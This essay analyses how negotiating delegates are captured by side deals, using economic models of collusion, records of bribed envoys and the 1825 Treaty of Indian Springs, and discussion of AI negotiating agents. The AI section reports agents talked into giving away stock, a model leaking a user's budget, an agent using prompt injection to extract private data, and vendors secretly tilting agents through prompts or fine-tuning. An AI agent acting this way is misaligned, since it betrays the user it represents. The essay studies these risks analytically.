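# Capture of negotiating delegates through side deals, from bribed diplomats to AI vendors

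## How a negotiator can be bought, and who can be bought when the negotiator is software

People and states often have someone else negotiate for them. A homeowner hires an estate agent, an injured worker hires a lawyer, and a state sends an ambassador. The principal is the person, group or state being represented, the delegate negotiates for the principal, and the counterparty is the other side. A delegate may be a human being or an AI system, and the motives for using either are much the same. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of AI agents in markets, mentions three: the delegate's time costs less, the delegate is more skilled, or the principal wants to stay anonymous. Disney, for example, bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners would not learn who wanted it and raise their prices.

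A delegate knows the principal's business, speaks in the principal's name and does much of the work out of sight, so the counterparty has good reason to try to win the delegate over. A side deal is an arrangement, usually hidden from the principal, that gives the delegate, or the delegate's supplier if the delegate is software, a reason to favour someone else. A delegate is captured when it serves another party's interest while still appearing to serve the principal. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, gives everyday cases: brokers who favour buyers with future business to offer, attorneys who accommodate opposing counsel at the client's expense, and property managers who copy keys for tenants without asking the landlord.

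The damage from capture is the tilt, the difference between the terms a captured delegate obtains and those a loyal one would have obtained. A tilt can affect the price, a delivery date or a liability clause. Sometimes a single leaked fact produces it. Each side has a reservation price, the worst terms it would accept, and a buyer who learns the seller's has little reason to offer much more.

### What a tilt of one million costs each party

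Suppose a seller's delegate earns 2% of the sale price. The buyer would pay 14 million for the property, and the seller, if pressed, would accept 13 million. Dropping the price from 14 million to 13 million cuts the delegate's commission by only 20,000, from 280,000 to 260,000, but saves the buyer a million. Any secret payment between 20,000 and 1 million therefore leaves both better off. If the buyer pays the delegate 200,000, the delegate nets 180,000 and the buyer nets 800,000.

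The seller loses 1 million on the price and saves 20,000 on the commission, a net loss of 980,000, which is exactly the sum the buyer and the delegate have to share. In general, with a commission rate *c* and a tilt *T*, the delegate needs at least *cT* and the buyer will pay at most *T*, so the room for a side deal is (1 − *c*)*T*. A higher commission narrows that room slowly. At 10% the delegate would want at least 100,000, and the buyer could still offer nearly ten times as much. The room closes only when the delegate keeps every extra unit of the price, at which point the delegate is bargaining as an owner would. (The arithmetic leaves out the risk of detection and punishment, which raises the sum a delegate will ask for.)

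Percentage fees are common for human agents, as Shahidi and colleagues note. These fees reward effort, but only weakly at the margin, because an agent on a 2% fee keeps just 2% of the last million negotiated.

Cash in an envelope is only one way to pay:

- **Cash:** one payment for one result, as in the example.
- **A pension:** a regular payment that lasts as long as the delegate stays useful.
- **A later job:** employment or business from the counterparty after the negotiation ends.
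- **A commission:** a fee for each deal or customer, such as the kickback a brokerage pays a financial adviser for sending trades its way.
- **A stake in the outcome:** shares, land or debt whose value depends on the terms the principal accepts.
- **A threat:** harm to the delegate's career, family or liberty if the principal does too well.

The later job is the slipperiest of these, because nobody has to promise anything. It is enough that the delegate expects an offer.

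### Bad results without a side deal

A poor bargain does not prove capture, because a loyal delegate can also lose the argument. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (July 2026) described how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. Nobody had paid the agent's supplier. The journalists were persuasive, and the agent was too obliging. *Loyal Agents* (2026) documents costlier versions of the same weakness. In a simulated rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other side, and in financial-advice scenarios it changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

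Some of these tricks have no close human equivalent. In prompt injection, a counterparty plants text in a message or document, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job and rental contracts. In one, an agent used prompt injection to try to extract the other side's private information.

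Cheong and colleagues count successful manipulation of this kind as "third-party capture", since the user ends up just as badly served. But this wider usage obscures a difference between manipulation and side deals. Manipulation happens within the conversation, so it usually leaves a trace in the transcript, and a more capable or more suspicious delegate may resist it. A side deal is made before the conversation, so greater skill doesn't protect against it and may even help a captured delegate hide its bias.

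Incompetence is harder to tell from capture. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a week-long market it ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then haggled over the real belongings with no human intervention. In the version that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either its strongest model of the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

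The participants did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Each model represented 28 of the participants once, and 11 of those 28 preferred Haiku's results. These were volunteers from one company trading small things, and the owner of a 14-million property would presumably hire a valuer. Still, a person who cannot see that they lost $27 on a $65 bike cannot ask whether their negotiator was weak or disloyal.

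A delegate may also be skilled and loyal but badly informed. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, the agents learned their users' tastes from a five-minute chat. They then matched the users' own rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

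A single deal rarely shows whether a delegate is incompetent, gullible or captured, but the three fail in different patterns over many deals. An incompetent delegate does badly against nearly everyone, and a gullible one does badly against anyone willing to manipulate it. A captured delegate does badly when a particular party stands to gain, and may do excellent work the rest of the time.

### How companies build and run an AI delegate

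Companies already sell AI systems that deal with outsiders for a user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which argues over bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet in ChatGPT that lets agents help users choose products and complete purchases. Wilson's *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (2026) treats this as part of a broader shift towards customers who send software in their place. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers reconcile a client's interest with a fair result, and is working on norms for negotiation between models.

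Such a product runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output, and training sets their values. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In later rounds, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can check it by reading the code.

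Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. For instance, a property company might fine-tune a general model on records of past sales. Some firms, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build their own models, while others, such as Harvey and Sierra, customise other developers' models.

A system prompt, the instructions that the company running an application adds to whatever the user types, can change how an agent behaves without changing the model's weights. In *Project Deal*, the interview answers went into system prompts, and one participant's agent haggled in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as instructed. Those instructions came from the user, but they usually come from the company and can override the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a published specification under which a model should obey the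 deploying platform first, then the developer, then the user, and points out that secret company instructions could conflict with the user's own.

Hosting, finally, means running the finished model on computers, normally in a data centre. The user's messages travel there, and the replies travel back.

Any company that supplies part of this chain is a vendor. The parties differ in what they control and in how much of it the user could observe:

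| Party | What it can change | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The goal, the limits, the reservation price, the authority to sign | All of it |
| Application maker | The system prompt, the choice of model, the tools, which offers and documents reach the model | The screen and the result, sometimes a plan of action, seldom the system prompt |
| Fine-tuner | The weights, through added examples | Usually nothing, often not even the fine-tuner's name |
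| Model developer | The training data, the scoring of answers, the ranking of instructions, later updates | Published descriptions, and in some cases the weights, which few users could interpret |
| Cloud host | Which version runs, filters on messages, the computing power behind each reply | Speed and outages |
| Governments over each of these | What law, licensing or pressure compels the others to do | Public laws and rulings, but no secret orders |

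If the seller of the 14-million property used an AI delegate instead, the buyer could not bribe it with 200,000. But the price could still come down if a line in the system prompt favoured a quick closing, if the model had been fine-tuned on examples in which sellers take the second offer, or if a filter dropped a rival bidder's message before it reached the model. In each case, the seller would see a polite negotiation and a price of 13 million.

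Some products give the user a better view. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in its coding tool that displays the whole plan for the user to edit and approve before the agent acts. But a list of planned steps doesn't necessarily explain why the agent ranked one offer above another, and asking the agent may not help. Cheong and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and others in which models gave plausible explanations that left out the feature that had swayed the answer. A bribed envoy knows about the bribe and can confess to it, but a model may hold no record that anyone altered it, so the only witnesses, if there are any, work for the vendor.

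One company can also appear in several places in the table. A shopper who haggles with a marketplace through its own agent lets the counterparty choose the delegate. Shahidi and colleagues call agents provided by a platform "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, and distinguish them from agents that users bring with them. The platform's agent is convenient and has access to better data, but the platform may use it to steer customers towards its own preferred options.

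### Who is left to pay

Software gains nothing from a bribe because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, a program can be instructed to pursue money but doesn't benefit from having it. This lack of a personal stake also removes a safeguard. Human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose their income, reputation or freedom if they don't, and Cheong and colleagues observe that an AI agent has none of these to lose.

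The vendors, however, are open to outside influence. They have owners who want revenue, employees whom an outsider can pay or threaten just as they could an envoy, large customers who can ask for favours, and regulators who can withhold a licence. Every form of side deal on the earlier list has a corporate version. Sellers can pay an application maker for each buyer it sends them, a cloud host can own shares in one of the negotiating parties, and an engineer can expect a job with one.

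An AI negotiator can be compromised without any payment from an outsider. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest in the developer's own business model, for example where the developer profits from keeping users engaged. It argues that the conflict breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not harm follows, and that correcting the system's behaviour does not remove it, because the same developer with the same interest makes the next decision too. Users would have trouble discovering such conflicts. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, no rule currently requires developers or deployers to disclose them.

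The buyer of one property gains at most a million from capturing one delegate, whereas a vendor whose model negotiates 100,000 deals could shift 100 million by tilting each deal by 1,000, an amount small enough for each principal to miss. But a side deal with a vendor may be harder to keep secret than a bribe, because it may need the silence of engineers, accountants and managers rather than just one envoy, and it may leave contracts and logs behind.

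So it is unclear whether replacing the envoy with software makes a principal safer or less safe. We need evidence on whether the risk of capture moves from the individual negotiator to the companies behind the model and the governments with power over them. If it does, we also need to know whether a vendor is harder to buy than a person, and whether anyone would notice.

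## What economic models say about secret payments to a negotiator

Economists started to model secret payments in the 1980s, mostly with inspectors and regulators in mind. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) set out the three parties that most later models share: a principal who cannot observe the facts, a supervisor who may observe them, and an agent who gains if they stay hidden. In a negotiation, the delegate is the supervisor and the counterparty is the agent. Economists call the side deal between them a side contract.

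In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faults and reports to the factory owner, who sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment, a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the reports are bad. But if the engineer and the worker can trade favours in secret, they will send whichever report brings them the most money jointly and share the money, no matter how the owner ties pay to the reports. The worker then has no reason to be careful, the reports are worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

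This is an extreme case, because the secret favours cost nothing to deliver and the owner has no other evidence of quality. An owner with some independent measure of the result could tie the engineer's pay to it.

### The reward that keeps a delegate honest

Bribery is usually less efficient than a salary. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, assumed that a favour worth 1 to the recipient costs the giver 1 + *k*. The extra *k* covers the legal risk, the recipient's distaste for the arrangement, and the waste in paying with dinners and entertainment when the recipient would prefer cash. (They write it as a Greek lambda.) Their three parties are Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly that the agency regulates, but the reasoning carries over to the property sale:

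1. The buyer is either keen, and would pay 14 million, or ordinary, and would pay 13 million. Only the buyer knows which.
2. The delegate sometimes finds proof that the buyer is keen, such as a letter from the buyer's bank. The delegate can hide the proof but cannot forge it.
3. The buyer learns what the delegate has found and can offer a payment for silence.
4. The delegate either shows the seller the proof or reports finding nothing. With proof, the seller holds out for 14 million. Without it, the seller accepts 13 million.

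A side deal is worth making only when the delegate holds proof. Let *G* be the buyer's gain from silence, here 1 million, and let *R* be the extra pay the delegate gets from the seller for producing the proof. To buy silence, the buyer has to make up for the lost *R*, which costs (1 + *k*)*R*. The buyer will not bother if that is at least as much as the gain:

(1 + *k*)*R* ≥ *G*, or *R* ≥ *G* / (1 + *k*).

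Economists call a contract that meets this condition collusion-proof. If *k* is 0.25, the seller has to promise the delegate 800,000 for the proof and keeps only 200,000 of the extra million. Suppose half of all buyers are keen and the delegate finds proof in 60% of those cases. The seller then pays the reward in 30% of sales. Averaged over all sales, the reward is 240,000 and the price rises by 300,000. If the delegate's ordinary fee is more than the remaining 60,000, the seller is better off without the delegate. If *k* is zero, nothing remains, as in Tirole's factory.

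A 2% commission also rewards the delegate for a higher price, but only by 20,000. That would be enough to deter a secret payment only if the buyer had to spend 50 for every 1 the delegate received.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can also save money by reducing what the firm could gain from the agency's silence. An efficient firm profits by passing itself off as inefficient and collecting the more generous payment meant for a firm with high costs. If Congress gives inefficient firms a contract that mostly reimburses their costs, an efficient firm gains less from the pretence and has less reason to bribe the agency. But a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them, so prices rise and output falls. The threat of bribery therefore harms the public even though no one pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules that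 organisations adopt to prevent it to the larger part under water.

They also found that willingness to pay does not determine who captures the agency. The agency can only withhold information, so it has nothing to sell to consumers, who benefit when the information is revealed. Interest groups with different goals do not necessarily offset each other's influence. In one version, local residents want less output because of pollution, and the firm wants its costs kept secret. Both gain when Congress does not know the firm's costs, and strengthening the residents' group increases the firm's profit.

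### When the principal deals with the counterparty directly

A principal who distrusts a delegate may gain nothing by also dealing directly with the counterparty. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), the principal either contracts with both a supervisor and an agent, who can collude with each other, or contracts only with the supervisor, who is free to set terms with the agent. The principal does equally well under both arrangements, provided the contracts are the best available.

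The result depends on bargaining between the colluders. The supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs and tries to keep as much of the gain as possible, so the two fail to agree on some profitable lies, which benefits the principal. Direct contact would let the principal offer the agent a better alternative to colluding, but this would also make the colluders' bargaining more efficient, which hurts the principal. The extra channel therefore gives the principal no advantage. This equivalence may not hold generally. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues cite work by Celik in which the supervisor has a different kind of information and direct contracting does strictly better.

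They also found that a better-informed supervisor is not always more useful. A supervisor who knows nothing is no help, but one who knows the agent's costs exactly has nothing left to bargain over with the agent, so the two act as a single party. A vendor that ran the delegates on both sides of a negotiation and could read both reservation prices would come close to being this fully informed supervisor.

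Bargaining power also matters once the colluders can threaten each other. In *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022) let the stronger colluder demand a share by threatening to send the principal a damaging report. If the agent is stronger, the supervisor approves whatever the agent wants and is worthless to the principal. One remedy is to stop agents from choosing their own supervisors. Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite an experiment in India by Duflo and others, in which randomly assigned auditors reported more pollution than auditors the firms had picked, and actual pollution fell. The "bowling-shoe" agent that a marketplace lends to its shoppers has the same weakness as a hand-picked auditor.

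### Commitment, and what secrecy does to it

Besides finding things out, a delegate can help by conceding less readily than the principal would. The idea goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which covers subjects from tariff talks to the estate agent and the customer. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* summarises it, a delegate with irreversible instructions to follow a strategy commits the principal to that strategy.

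*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example. A proposer makes either a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $1. The high offer reverses these amounts, and if the responder refuses either offer, both get nothing. The proposer makes the low offer, knowing that the responder will accept $1 rather than get nothing.

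Now the responder publicly hires a delegate, under a contract that pays a fee only for accepting a high offer or refusing a low one. This delegate would refuse a low offer, so the proposer makes a high one. The responder receives $5, minus the fee and the other costs of hiring. The responder gains from hiring if these costs total less than $4, since it would have received $1 without a delegate.

All this works because the proposer can read the contract. If the contract is secret, the responder could have told the delegate to accept any offer. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts do not work as commitments if everyone knows both that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating the delegate and that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail in practice, and that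 terms the principal wrote for other reasons, such as sharing risk, may then commit the delegate as a side effect.

Koçkesen and Ok are more optimistic about secret contracts. Even a proposer who cannot read the contract can see that the responder has hired a delegate. A proposer who reasons that the responder would not pay a delegate to accept a poor offer the responder would have accepted alone will assume the contract is tough and offer the higher amount. The argument requires that the responder and the delegate cannot secretly rewrite the contract later. It also gets weaker as delegates get cheaper, because a person who hands a negotiation to an app may only want to save time.

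A side deal destroys the commitment even when the official contract is public. In the dollar example, the proposer gains $4 more from an accepted low offer than from a high one. The delegate who accepts the low offer gives up only the fee, which is below $4 whenever the delegate was worth hiring. The proposer can therefore always afford to buy the delegate off, unless there is a penalty for getting caught. The responder has then paid to hire a tough negotiator and still gets only the dollar.

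A property seller can partly commit to a price by setting a minimum. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2004) studies a seller who pays commission only on the amount above such a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 13.5 million and the commission is 30% of anything beyond it. At 14 million the delegate earns 150,000, compared with 280,000 under a flat 2% commission. But letting the price fall to the minimum now costs the delegate the whole 150,000, compared with 10,000 under the flat commission. The buyer's possible gain from a side deal also falls, from 1 million to 500,000. However, the seller turns away any buyer who would have paid 13.3 million. Cai and Cont found that incentives and commitment are substitutes, and that the seller should give stronger delegates more discretion and stronger incentives than weaker ones.

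A delegate can settle for less than the principal would without being corrupt. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, modelled a diplomat who knows what an agreement would cost the country and a president who does not. The diplomat gets credit only for deals the diplomat signs. In the same circumstances, the diplomat accepts lower offers than the president would, but signs only when the cost is low enough, while the uninformed president also signs high-cost agreements. Sending the diplomat can therefore benefit the president, though only in the early stages of the talks. A fair measure of tilt thus compares the delegate with a loyal one who had the same information, since the terms the principal would have held out for may be a poor guide. Kosterina also found that the other side's payoff rises when the president's and the diplomat's interests move closer together, so a split between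 them does not always help the other side.

### Adding the chance of discovery

The original arithmetic for the property sale ignored the risk of getting caught. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the side deal, and *L* what the delegate would then lose in income, reputation and perhaps liberty. On top of the 20,000 in lost commission, the delegate now expects to lose an average of *pL*, while the buyer still gains at most 1 million. The side deal pays only if

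20,000 + *pL* < 1,000,000.

If the delegate stands to lose 2 million, *p* has to reach 49% to deter the deal. The required chance depends heavily on *L*:

| Delegate's loss if caught | Chance of discovery needed to deter the deal |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | Even certain discovery is not enough |
| 1 million | 98% |
| 2 million | 49% |
| 10 million | 9.8% |
| 50 million | About 2% |

Punishing the buyer also helps. If the buyer would lose 2 million too, the two losses add up and the threshold falls from 49% to 24.5%. In every case, *p* is the chance as the parties perceive it, so an audit they don't know about won't deter them.

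### The same inequality for an AI vendor

In an example with invented figures, a vendor charges a flat subscription, so it loses no commission when its model accepts a worse price, but exposure of a side deal would cost it 5 billion in customers, fines and market value. A side deal worth 10 million to a counterparty then makes sense only if the chance of exposure is below 0.2%. By this measure, the vendor is far harder to bribe than the estate agent.

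But the vendor cannot lose more than 5 billion. If a tilt is worth 50 billion, even certain exposure does not deter it, because the counterparty could pay the vendor 10 billion and both would come out ahead. Few single deals are that large, but tilts of 1,000 each, as in the earlier example, can add up. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the scheme. Over 100,000 deals the chance of exposure is 9.5% and the expected loss is about 476 million, well above the 100 million gained, so the vendor should stay honest. After ten million deals the gain is 10 billion and exposure is almost certain, but the loss is still 5 billion. (This assumes exposure comes after the deals are done. Early discovery would cut the gain.)

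The vendor's employees have far less to lose. An engineer who can single-handedly alter the model or its system prompt might lose the equivalent of 3 million in salary, savings and liberty. A counterparty with 10 million at stake could pay the engineer 4 million, and even certain exposure would not deter either of them. So the 5 billion the vendor stands to lose protects users only to the extent that it makes the vendor watch its own staff. The vendor then faces Tirole's problem itself, as the principal, with the engineer as the one who has inside knowledge.

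### Threats instead of bribes

A counterparty can also punish a delegate who refuses. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that influence officials with both bribes and threats of punishment. In the property example, let *H* be the harm, in money terms, that the delegate expects from refusing the buyer. The delegate now accepts the deal if the bribe plus *H* exceeds 20,000 + *pL*. If *H* is 600,000, the chance of discovery needed to deter the deal rises from 49% to 79%.

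Threats are attractive because one that works never has to be carried out. They can also replace payment. If the delegate has a 10% chance of being discovered and would then lose 2 million, the expected cost of going along is 220,000. A threat of anything worse is enough by itself, and it leaves no bank transfer for investigators to find. A government can threaten a vendor in the same way if it can withhold the vendor's licence.

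*¿Plata o Plomo?* predicts that as threats become cheaper, corruption becomes more frequent and officials less able, because talented people avoid jobs that expose them to harm. It also predicts that immunity from corruption charges reduces corruption where courts are weak, a result that a model with bribes alone cannot produce. This is presumably because a pressure group there can use a false accusation as its punishment. If so, heavier penalties for captured delegates have a drawback that the simple inequality omits. Raising *L* deters side deals, but it also strengthens the threat from a blackmailer who can fabricate evidence.

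### Promises that no court will enforce

Nearly all of these results assume that the colluders keep their promises, which looks false for bribery. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues treat side contracts as fully enforceable and acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve. In practice, neither the buyer nor the delegate can sue if the other breaks the deal. A delegate who is paid in advance may take the money and negotiate honestly anyway. If the buyer promises to pay afterwards, the delegate has to trust someone who is cheating a third party.

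Tirole suggested that repeated dealings, social custom and a sense of honour enforce secret deals in place of the courts. Mookherjee and Tsumagari have in mind close-knit trades, such as kitchen remodelling, where brokers and builders meet again on other jobs and people hear who keeps their promises. Most hidden rewards are not money, because cash would serve as evidence. A defence contractor who hires a former official, for example, can always say that the official is talented.

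If relationships enforce side deals, then short relationships should be safer for the principal. Tirole cited rotating managers, hiring outside consultants, and the mobile corps of French civil servants as possible responses to side deals. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor may be a more reliable partner in a side deal than an envoy on a single mission, because it has lasting relationships with large customers and investors who can reward it for years through ordinary business.

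The models also take *k*, *p* and *L* as given, and they cannot be used to estimate those values in practice or how common capture is. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, the principal pays enough to prevent every bribe, so an absence of bribery scandals could mean that principals are paying heavily for loyalty or that *p* is so low that nobody gets caught.

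## What diplomatic archives show about paid envoys and ministers

Diplomats have been taking money from the other side for centuries. In Europe from the 1490s to the French Revolution, payments between courts were so common that it is hard to separate ordinary business from bribery. Norrhem and Thomson (2020), in *Subsidies, diplomacy, and state formation in Europe, 1494–1789*, list France, Spain, England and the Dutch Republic as the most important payers. The main recipients were Sweden, Denmark, the Swiss cantons, several German and Italian states, and also the Dutch. The sums could make up a large share of a state's revenue, for the payer as well as the recipient.

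### A subsidy to a state and a pension to its minister

Norrhem and Thomson define a subsidy as money that one sovereign pays another for military or political help, usually under a formal agreement. In 1495, for example, Charles VIII of France had excellent cavalry and artillery for his war in Italy but lacked infantry, so his agents at Turin agreed to pay the Swiss for 12,000 soldiers. France also wanted control over the cantons for strategic reasons. The practice spread across the continent. Norrhem's history of French subsidies to Sweden covers 1631 to 1796.

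A subsidy can be a fair trade because the state that provides the help also gets the money. A pension to a minister goes to someone other than that state. Suppose France pays the Swedish crown to enter a war. The crown can weigh the money against the cost of fighting and refuse if the offer is too low. If France instead pays a Swedish councillor to recommend the war, he keeps the money while the crown still bears the cost of fighting.

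In practice, public subsidies and private payments were hard to tell apart. Norrhem and Thomson point out that statesmen used words such as "pension", "gift", "favour" and "gratification" loosely, so the word in a document does not show who kept the money. Public subsidies could also favour particular groups within the receiving state, giving them a private reason to support the alliance. In the Swiss cantons, some leading men drew so much foreign money that historians call them *Pensionsherren*, or "pension lords". Historians still argue over how to judge them. Andreas Suter asks in the title of his essay on French money in Switzerland whether this was corruption or patronage.

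For a principal, it matters less what anyone called the payment than whether the principal knew about it and could have stopped it.

### Bribes that may have bought nothing

Talleyrand, Napoleon's foreign minister, is a famous example of a negotiator who took money from all sides. The International Law Commission, the group of jurists that drafts rules of international law for the United Nations, discussed him in a June 1966 debate on bribery. According to the *Summary record of the 863rd meeting* (1966), Paul Reuter of France said that every government that negotiated with France had corrupted Talleyrand, and that Napoleon was aware of it. But Reuter said nobody could claim that corruption had produced France's consent to the treaties it signed. Antonio de Luna of Spain agreed that Talleyrand had accepted the gifts and still defended French interests.

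If they were right, the payments did not tilt the text of the treaties, and in that respect the foreign governments wasted their money. Perhaps the governments were paying for a quick hearing, or feared how Talleyrand would treat the only one that had not paid. Napoleon's knowledge of the payments also matters, because a principal who knows about the money can discount the minister's advice or let foreigners cover part of the minister's salary.

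But Reuter and de Luna were repeating common knowledge, and neither cited a document. To be sure that the gifts changed nothing, we would need to know which treaties Talleyrand would have signed without them.

### A failed offer to a Cherokee leader

Two land negotiations in the American South in the 1820s are much better documented. In October 1823, U.S. commissioners Duncan Campbell and James Meriwether went to the Cherokee council to buy the nation's land in Georgia. The Cherokees had already resolved not to sell. According to a history on the website Electric Scotland, the War Department still believed that "a little perseverance and judicious management" might overcome their reluctance, and allowed the commissioners about $35,000 for the negotiations.

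On 21 October 1823, the commissioners Campbell and Meriwether sent the council a courteous letter saying they would deeply regret finding their confidence in the nation misplaced (*Letter to the council of the Cherokee Nation*). William McIntosh, a chief of the neighbouring Creek Nation, dated a letter to the Cherokee leader John Ross the same day. The catalogue entry for the Gilcrease Museum's *Photocopies of Letter to John Ross from William McIntosh* describes it as an offer of $12,000 for agreeing to a treaty surrendering the Cherokee lands in Georgia.

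The offer failed, and the Cherokees refused to sell. Ross soon joined a delegation that argued with the Secretary of War in writing against removal.

The letter shows the sum, the date and what McIntosh wanted, but not whose money it was. The commissioners had a fund almost three times as large as the offer, and the shared date is suggestive, but neither fact proves that they were behind it. The case also shows one limit on bribery, since Ross could not have delivered the land alone. The commissioners had to deal with the whole council. Buying a group's decision requires paying more people, and each new offer adds a risk that someone will refuse and reveal it.

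### The Treaty of Indian Springs

Sixteen months later, McIntosh was the one receiving a side deal. Campbell and Meriwether wanted the Creek land in Georgia, partly to honour an 1802 agreement between the federal government and the state. They tried to persuade the Creek National Council, the nation's governing body, to sell. McIntosh then invited the two men to a resort he owned at Indian Springs, where he and about fifty other Creeks signed a treaty on 12 February 1825. It gave up all the Creek land in Georgia and, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Indian Springs (1825)*, three million acres in Alabama.

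In return, the *Treaty with the Creeks, 1825* promised the Creeks who moved west of the Mississippi an equal area of land there and $400,000 in instalments. Some of its terms suited the signers personally. Campbell and Meriwether were to hand out the first $200,000 themselves, at the signers' request. In a supplement two days later, the commissioners agreed to pay another $25,000 for two pieces of land that McIntosh claimed, including the resort. The Encyclopedia of Alabama estimates that about half of the $400,000 would have gone directly to McIntosh and his friends.

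The commissioners could make these payments without a secret fund. The treaty papers recorded the $25,000 as a purchase of land, and the resort did have extensive buildings on it. The money for McIntosh's friends came out of the price of the nation's land, so it may have cost the United States nothing extra. The buyer in the earlier property example had to use their own savings to bribe the seller's delegate, but the commissioners could reward the delegates with money that should have gone to the principal.

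The treaty was bound to become public, so McIntosh was almost certain to be discovered, and the penalty turned out to be death. By the earlier inequality, only a very large payment should have tempted him. But the risk may have looked smaller because the United States promised in the treaty to protect the emigrating Creeks against the hostility of whites "and of all others", which presumably included other Creeks. Despite this promise, on 30 April 1825 a Creek police force known as the law menders, acting on the National Council's orders, killed McIntosh, his son-in-law Samuel Hawkins and another signer, Etomme Tustunnuggee.

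The payments may not have changed McIntosh's mind. The letter to Ross suggests he had been promoting land sales since at least 1823. But the commissioners needed only someone who would sign in the nation's name, and by rewarding a man who was already willing, they got a treaty the council had not agreed to.

### How the United States replaced the treaty

The Senate had consented to the treaty on 3 March 1825, less than three weeks after the signing, and President John Quincy Adams ratified it within days. Adams explained in a message of January 1826, printed in an extract from the United States Senate proceedings, that he had believed a large majority of the Creek chiefs supported it. He had relied on the commissioners' own journal and a letter from one of them.

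Ratification gives a government time to examine what its envoys have signed. Here it protected only the buyer, the United States, because the treaty bound both nations once the American side ratified it, and the Creek council had no equivalent step. Even the American review depended on information from the people who had made the deal.

After the Creeks protested, Adams sent General Edmund Gaines to investigate. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Second Treaty of Washington (1826)*, Gaines came to agree with the Creek leaders that the signers had no authority to make the treaty. From what Gaines had gathered, Adams told the Senate, McIntosh's party numbered no more than 400 people. Creek leaders including Opothle Yoholo and Little Prince then went to Washington and negotiated a replacement:

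| | Indian Springs, 1825 | Washington, 1826 |
|---|---|---|
| Land given up | Creek land in Georgia and about 3 million acres in Alabama | Creek land in Georgia |
| Money | $400,000 in instalments | $217,600 once, plus $20,000 a year for ever |
| Creek side | McIntosh and about fifty others | The nation's principal chiefs |

The same land came up for negotiation twice in a year, first with a paid delegate and then with delegates the nation had chosen. At 5% interest, a permanent income of $20,000 a year is worth $400,000, which brings the cash value of the second treaty to about $617,600. By this estimate, the Creeks got at least $200,000 more than under the first treaty and kept three million acres. The comparison leaves out the western land promised in 1825, whose value to people who did not want to move is hard to judge.

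Even so, the difference between the treaties is an imperfect measure of how much the side deal changed the terms, because the killings and protests had changed the bargaining by 1826. A loyal delegate in 1825 might have sold nothing, in which case the side deal accounts for the whole treaty. Or he might have sold the Georgia land under pressure, as the chiefs did in 1826. Adams wrote that he saw no middle course between the new treaty and forcibly expelling the Creeks from Georgia, so the second negotiation was hardly free either.

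Adams also avoided any finding of bribery. He told the Senate that he did not need to decide on "the propriety of the manner in which it was negotiated". He said he replaced the treaty because most of the Creek Nation refused to carry it out. On 6 April 1826 the Senate voted 26 to 9 against asking Adams for evidence that the signers had lacked authority. Two weeks later it kept a clause declaring the old treaty null and void, although some senators had proposed saying only that it would no longer be enforced. The stated aim of the *Treaty with the Creeks, 1826* was likewise to remove all causes of dissatisfaction "without undertaking to decide upon the complaints".

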